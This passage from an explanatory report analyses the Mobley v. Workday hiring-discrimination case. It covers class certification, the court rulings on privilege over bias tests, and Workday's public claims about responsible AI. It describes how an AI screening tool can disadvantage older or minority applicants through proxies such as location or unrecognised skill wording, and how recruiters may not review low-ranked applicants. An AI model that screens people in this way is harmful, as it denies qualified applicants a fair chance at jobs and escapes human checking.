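The plaintiffs again point to rejections that came within hours, which a customer's own rule could also explain. They also cite a Workday witness's testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. At that scale, a biased tool could affect many people. But employers received about 13 applications for every offer, so most applications would fail even if the software were fair. The plaintiffs need to show that some groups do worse than others and that Workday's AI is the reason.

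Both sides can draw on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class over pay and promotions that local managers had largely decided. Workday's 2025 brief cited the Court's warning that people do not belong in one case merely because they all allege discrimination at the same company. Judge Lin's order cited another passage, under which a class could include every applicant whom a biased test might have harmed. The plaintiffs are in a stronger position if Workday's AI resembles a test that everyone took than if it is mainly a tool that thousands of recruiters use as they choose.

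### Workday's November 2026 filings

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed class certification (ECF 449) and asked the judge to decertify the age collective (ECF 450). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says the proposed classes cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers over six years. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

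Workday's argument about membership may be more damaging. The collective covers only people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and Workday says "there is no evidence" that this happened to the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who opted in. That does not prove that the AI never scored them. A person who applied to dozens of employers needs only one scored application to qualify, and the software reports its labels to employers, so applicants would not normally know. Still, the plaintiffs have to produce the missing evidence.

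Workday also compared two groups of employers that appear in the plaintiffs' declarations. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday counted 112 that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and said applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both. By that count, about four in five of these employers had the features off, which weakens any assumption that a rejection from an employer using Workday must have come from the AI.

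The declarations provide little evidence about whether the AI discriminates. They come from people who joined a lawsuit over being turned down, so one would expect them to report rejection and silence from employers whether the features were on or off. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeed at employers with the features on, then make the same comparison at employers with them off.

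Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the plaintiffs' data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious problem for the age claim, which depends on showing that older applicants do worse. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years or work history, but Mobley and others testified that they sometimes left such dates off their applications. Workday's objection about missing data concerns only age, so it leaves open what the expert found about race or sex. Workday's own bias tests might help answer these questions, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the company may withhold the data.

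The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the filings. Workday wants the court to dismiss the opt-ins' claims without prejudice, which would leave them free to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Many probably would not, because proving disparate impact takes statistics on large numbers of applicants, and each person would have to obtain and pay for that evidence on their own.

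## What has Workday told the public, and does it fit its responsible-AI claims?

Workday has denied the allegations since 2023, and by 2026 it was also making specific public claims about how its AI works. None of these claims flatly contradicts what Workday has told the court, but several are narrower than they sound. The claim about bias testing is the hardest to check, because Workday has persuaded the court to let it withhold the results.

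### How the public statements changed

Workday's early statements contained few facts. In 2023 it called the lawsuit "without merit", according to ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false*. In March 2024 it used the same phrase in a statement to Thibodeau of TechTarget and added, "We remain committed to responsible AI." When Judge Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims that July, Workday predicted that the remaining allegations would be "easily refuted", a prediction no court has tested.

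After Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age collective in May 2025, a Workday spokesperson called her order a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that "relies on allegations, not evidence" (Duffy, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech prevented people over 40*, CNN). That description was fair. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm writing for employers, likewise stressed that the judge had allowed group treatment "at least at this early stage". The spokesperson also said the claims would fail once Workday was "permitted to defend itself with the facts".

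In 2026 Workday said more about the AI itself. *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature* (McCann, 2026) quotes Kelly Trindel, whom it calls Workday's Chief Responsibility Officer, as saying in January that the company's AI "does not make hiring decisions and is not designed to automatically reject candidates".

The fullest public defense came in June 2026, after Judge Lin let the California-law claims proceed. A spokesperson told ITPro that the claims in the suit "are false" and made four points:

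- Workday's AI recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else".
- The technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".
- Workday rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups".
- Customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", and the tools are "designed with human oversight at their core".

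HRD's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* and an article by SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, carried the same statements about qualifications and testing. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday repeated in its November 2026 court filings that it had made none of the challenged decisions.

Workday has consistently denied the allegations, but its wording has changed from "without merit" to "false." A lawsuit can be without merit because the law does not cover software vendors, even if the software disadvantages older people. Calling the allegations false is a claim about the software itself. The change may reflect Judge Lin's rulings, which by June 2026 had rejected most of Workday's arguments about who the law covers.

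### What Workday means by responsible AI

Thibodeau reported that Workday uses "responsible AI" to mean AI with safeguards for qualities such as fairness, reliability and explainability. According to Duffy, Workday says that HiredScore AI uses "responsible AI" to grade top candidates and reduce the time recruiters spend on screening. Workday also says in its published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, and in its June 2026 statement it described testing as part of its Responsible AI program.

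The definition lists aims but no standard for meeting them, such as the largest gap between groups that Workday would accept. Whether the program achieves fairness therefore depends on what the tests measure and find.

### Does the AI make hiring decisions?

Workday's website advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". In recruiting, to disposition a candidate means to record the outcome of their application, often a rejection. Judge Lin quoted the line from Mobley's complaint in the July 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, as support for his claim that employers had handed part of their hiring over to Workday. The order also contains the phrase "make hiring decisions", but that phrase comes from Mobley's allegations.

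Workday's best reply is that the advertisement described the whole recruiting platform. Customers can set rules that reject people without any AI, for instance applicants who will not relocate. The advertised line does not mention AI, and Trindel's statement was only about the AI, so on this reading both are true.

That reply would be much weaker if a customer could have the platform automatically reject everyone the AI labeled "low". The court has not found that any customer does this.

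The two statements are in tension mainly because "hiring decisions" can mean different things. Workday appears to mean the final choice of whom to hire. For an applicant, the earlier choice of whom to interview can matter just as much. Judge Lin wrote that getting a "foot in the door" is at the heart of equal access to jobs.

Some commentators think responsibility should depend on who makes the final hiring decision. Constellation Research's *Should AI Be Blamed for Hiring Decisions* (2025) argues that the case "has no merit", partly because the AI did not make the final decision on its own. The firm, which discloses that it works closely with many large software vendors, calls it "absolutely wrong" to blame a vendor until AI hires people without human involvement. This is a coherent view of who ought to be responsible, but under Judge Lin's ruling, a vendor can be liable if its software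 takes part in the decision. Constellation Research also assumes that the vendor has only carried out its customers' policies, which the plaintiffs dispute.

### Can a tool that ignores age still disadvantage older applicants?

Hiring software can discriminate by age, race, sex or disability without being given that information, because other details in a resume may be related to it. Hilke Schellmann, who wrote a book about AI in hiring, told CNN about another company's tool that awarded more points for the word "baseball" than for "softball", although the job had nothing to do with sports. She thought the tool had probably analyzed resumes from people who often mentioned baseball. The plaintiffs in the Workday case make a similar argument about gaps in employment history, which they say can indicate a disability.

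For example, suppose 500 people under forty and 500 people over forty apply for a job that requires a particular skill. The AI never sees their ages. It labels applicants "strong" if it detects the skill, and the recruiter interviews only those applicants.

| Invented numbers | If the AI reads every resume correctly | If the AI misses an older name for the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants who have the skill | 270 | 300 |
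| Older applicants who have the skill | 150 | 300 |
| Younger applicants labeled "strong" | 270 (54%) | 270 (54%) |
| Older applicants labeled "strong" | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |

The labels are identical in both columns. In the first column, fewer older applicants have the skill. In the second, equal numbers have it, but half of the qualified older applicants lose their chance of an interview because they describe the skill in a way the AI does not recognize. The AI misses only 30 of the 300 qualified younger applicants. In both cases, Workday could truthfully say that its technology looked only at qualifications.

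The difference matters legally because the ADEA allows a practice that harms older people if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. An accurate test for a skill that the job requires would probably meet that standard. This is Workday's best reply, and Constellation Research makes a version of it by pointing out that rejected applicants over forty may be unqualified. Settling the question would require knowing which applicants were qualified as well as how they scored.

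Workday's statement about protected traits does not contradict disparate-impact law, but it only describes what the software considers. It does not answer the plaintiffs' claim about who does worse as a result. Good intentions would not answer that claim either, because even a tool adopted to increase diversity can create liability if its results disadvantage a protected group, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

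The word "only" is harder to defend, because Spotlight also considers the candidate's location, according to the joint letter the two sides filed in July 2025. An employer may have good reason to care about location, but it is not clearly a qualification, and where people live is often related to race.

### The May 2026 ruling on bias testing

Good test results would answer much of this criticism. If Workday had compared the scores of equally qualified people and found no gap between groups, the details the AI used would matter less. The plaintiffs have been trying to get the tests since at least 2025.

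They first asked which groups the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, accepted this in her discovery order of May 19, 2025. Workday could still have tested for bias, for example by estimating people's groups or changing details in otherwise identical resumes, but its answer leaves unclear how it compared groups.

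In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday hand over its testing data, code and results. Judge Beeler ruled on this and several other requests on May 29:

- **Bias testing.** Workday may withhold the data, the code and the results, because attorney-client privilege protects them.
- **Customers' applicant data.** Workday does not have to produce this, because it has no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand.
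- **Workforce filings.** Workday must produce its EEO-1 reports, in which employers give the race and sex of their staff by type of job. It must also produce its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which oversees federal contractors.
- **Applicants' names.** Judge Beeler saw no need to decide whether Workday had to reveal these, since the plaintiffs had already said they did not need them.

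Attorney-client privilege normally covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that computer code is technical work and that regulations, rather than lawyers, had determined how to run the tests. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an account by lawyers who defend employers, reports that the plaintiffs said "parking an attorney on a datafile" does not make it privileged.

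Judge Beeler agreed that facts are not privileged, but she accepted Workday's account of the testing. Workday said its lawyers had selected the data, the testing was for legal advice and not business, and it had given nothing to a regulator. She relied on a 2004 case, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, in which a court held that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyze them can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

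The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege. They pointed to the AI Fact Sheet, 2023 and 2024 testing data that they said Workday had failed to keep, and 2023 Spotlight testing data that they said it had shared with an outside auditor. Judge Beeler disagreed. On the fact sheet, Maatman and colleagues quote her as holding that Workday could mention the "mere existence" of its testing outside the lawsuit without losing the privilege. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on June 24, calling it "well-reasoned".

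Lawyers describe the scope of the ruling differently. Houston Harbaugh quotes Judge Beeler describing lawyer-directed tests of Candidate Skills Match, while Favro, in *AI Governance*, says the tests also covered Spotlight and Fetch. PYMNTS, summarizing an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reported that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its audits. Neither Houston Harbaugh nor Maatman and colleagues mention such an order, although raw data would not be privileged.

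### Can anyone outside Workday check its assurances?

Outsiders can check very little for now because they do not know which groups Workday compared, which versions of the software it tested, how large any gaps were, or whether it changed anything as a result. Favro reports that Judge Beeler rejected Workday's argument that the tests were irrelevant and found that the data had "probative value", even if it was "not the best evidence".

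The privilege is justified because a company needs candid legal advice on whether its product breaks the law. If plaintiffs could always obtain test results, some companies would avoid testing. A company can also claim privilege over favorable results, so Workday's secrecy is not evidence that its tools failed.

Still, Workday's public assurance is in tension with its claim of privilege. According to the fact sheet, testing takes place. A few weeks after Judge Beeler's ruling, Workday told the press that it tests "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". This describes only the purpose of the tests, but many readers will take it to mean that the tools passed. Arguing in court that they passed would be risky for Workday. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that defends itself with favorable results may have to hand over the data behind them.

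Workday could reply that it keeps its tests for legal advice separate from its other testing. Houston Harbaugh recommends separating tests for legal advice from tests for regulatory compliance. Such a split would explain how Workday's testing can be both part of a public program and confidential legal work. But under the reasoning of the May ruling, tests done for business purposes would not be protected, so Workday could publish those without revealing its lawyers' analysis.

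Customers may have trouble checking too. In SHRM's article, Shelly Pagac, an employment lawyer at Houston Harbaugh, advises employers to demand documentation of bias audits from their vendors. In HR Brew's *Workday's AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting*, the lawyer Ashlee Difuntorum suggests asking vendors how they prevent discrimination and writing the answer into the contract. But Favro cautions that a company can lose the privilege by circulating its tests more widely, so Workday has a reason not to show customers the tests its lawyers directed.

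The other way to check is to analyze real applications, and Judge Beeler's second ruling makes that harder. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data. Workday may disclose it when the law requires, but customers can go to court to block the disclosure. Maatman and colleagues report that some third parties the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on the problem.

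The workforce filings will help only a little, because EEO-1 reports count employees instead of applicants and do not record age. Judge Beeler considered them relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the filings may show what the company knew about possible disparities.

### Do people oversee the AI in practice?

Workday's claim that it designed its tools for human oversight fits its position in court. It told Judge Lin in 2025 that customers can review applications however they like, although it stresses to them the importance of human decision-making. Workday can reasonably say that a vendor cannot force recruiters to use the means of oversight it provides.

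According to McCann, Trindel also made the stronger claim that customers maintain human oversight throughout recruitment. This comes closest to a contradiction, because it describes what customers actually do, and Workday had told the court that it had no information about how they reviewed applications. However, the wording is McCann's paraphrase, and Trindel may have meant only that customers are free to step in.

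Workday's marketing of HiredScore adds to the tension. If recruiters spend less time on screening, they will probably give some applications less attention. This need not be worse for applicants, since a recruiter with hundreds of resumes may never have read them all carefully. Katy Tynan, an analyst at Forrester Research, suggested to Thibodeau that AI might even help reduce human bias. But a recruiter who never opens the low-ranked applications cannot notice that the AI has ranked someone wrongly. Recruiters also need to know that they are looking at an AI's judgment, but Jamie Kohn of Gartner, another research firm, told Thibodeau that recruiting managers "aren't always aware" of how vendors use AI.

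Customers also have reason to be wary of Workday's message, because a business with "full control" of its hiring is an obvious target for a lawsuit. Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer, told Thibodeau that the employer would ultimately be liable but could argue that the software was defective. He advised customers to seek contracts in which the vendor covers the cost of such claims. Pagac similarly warns employers that rely on a vendor's AI: "The employer's name is on the rejection notice, not the vendor."
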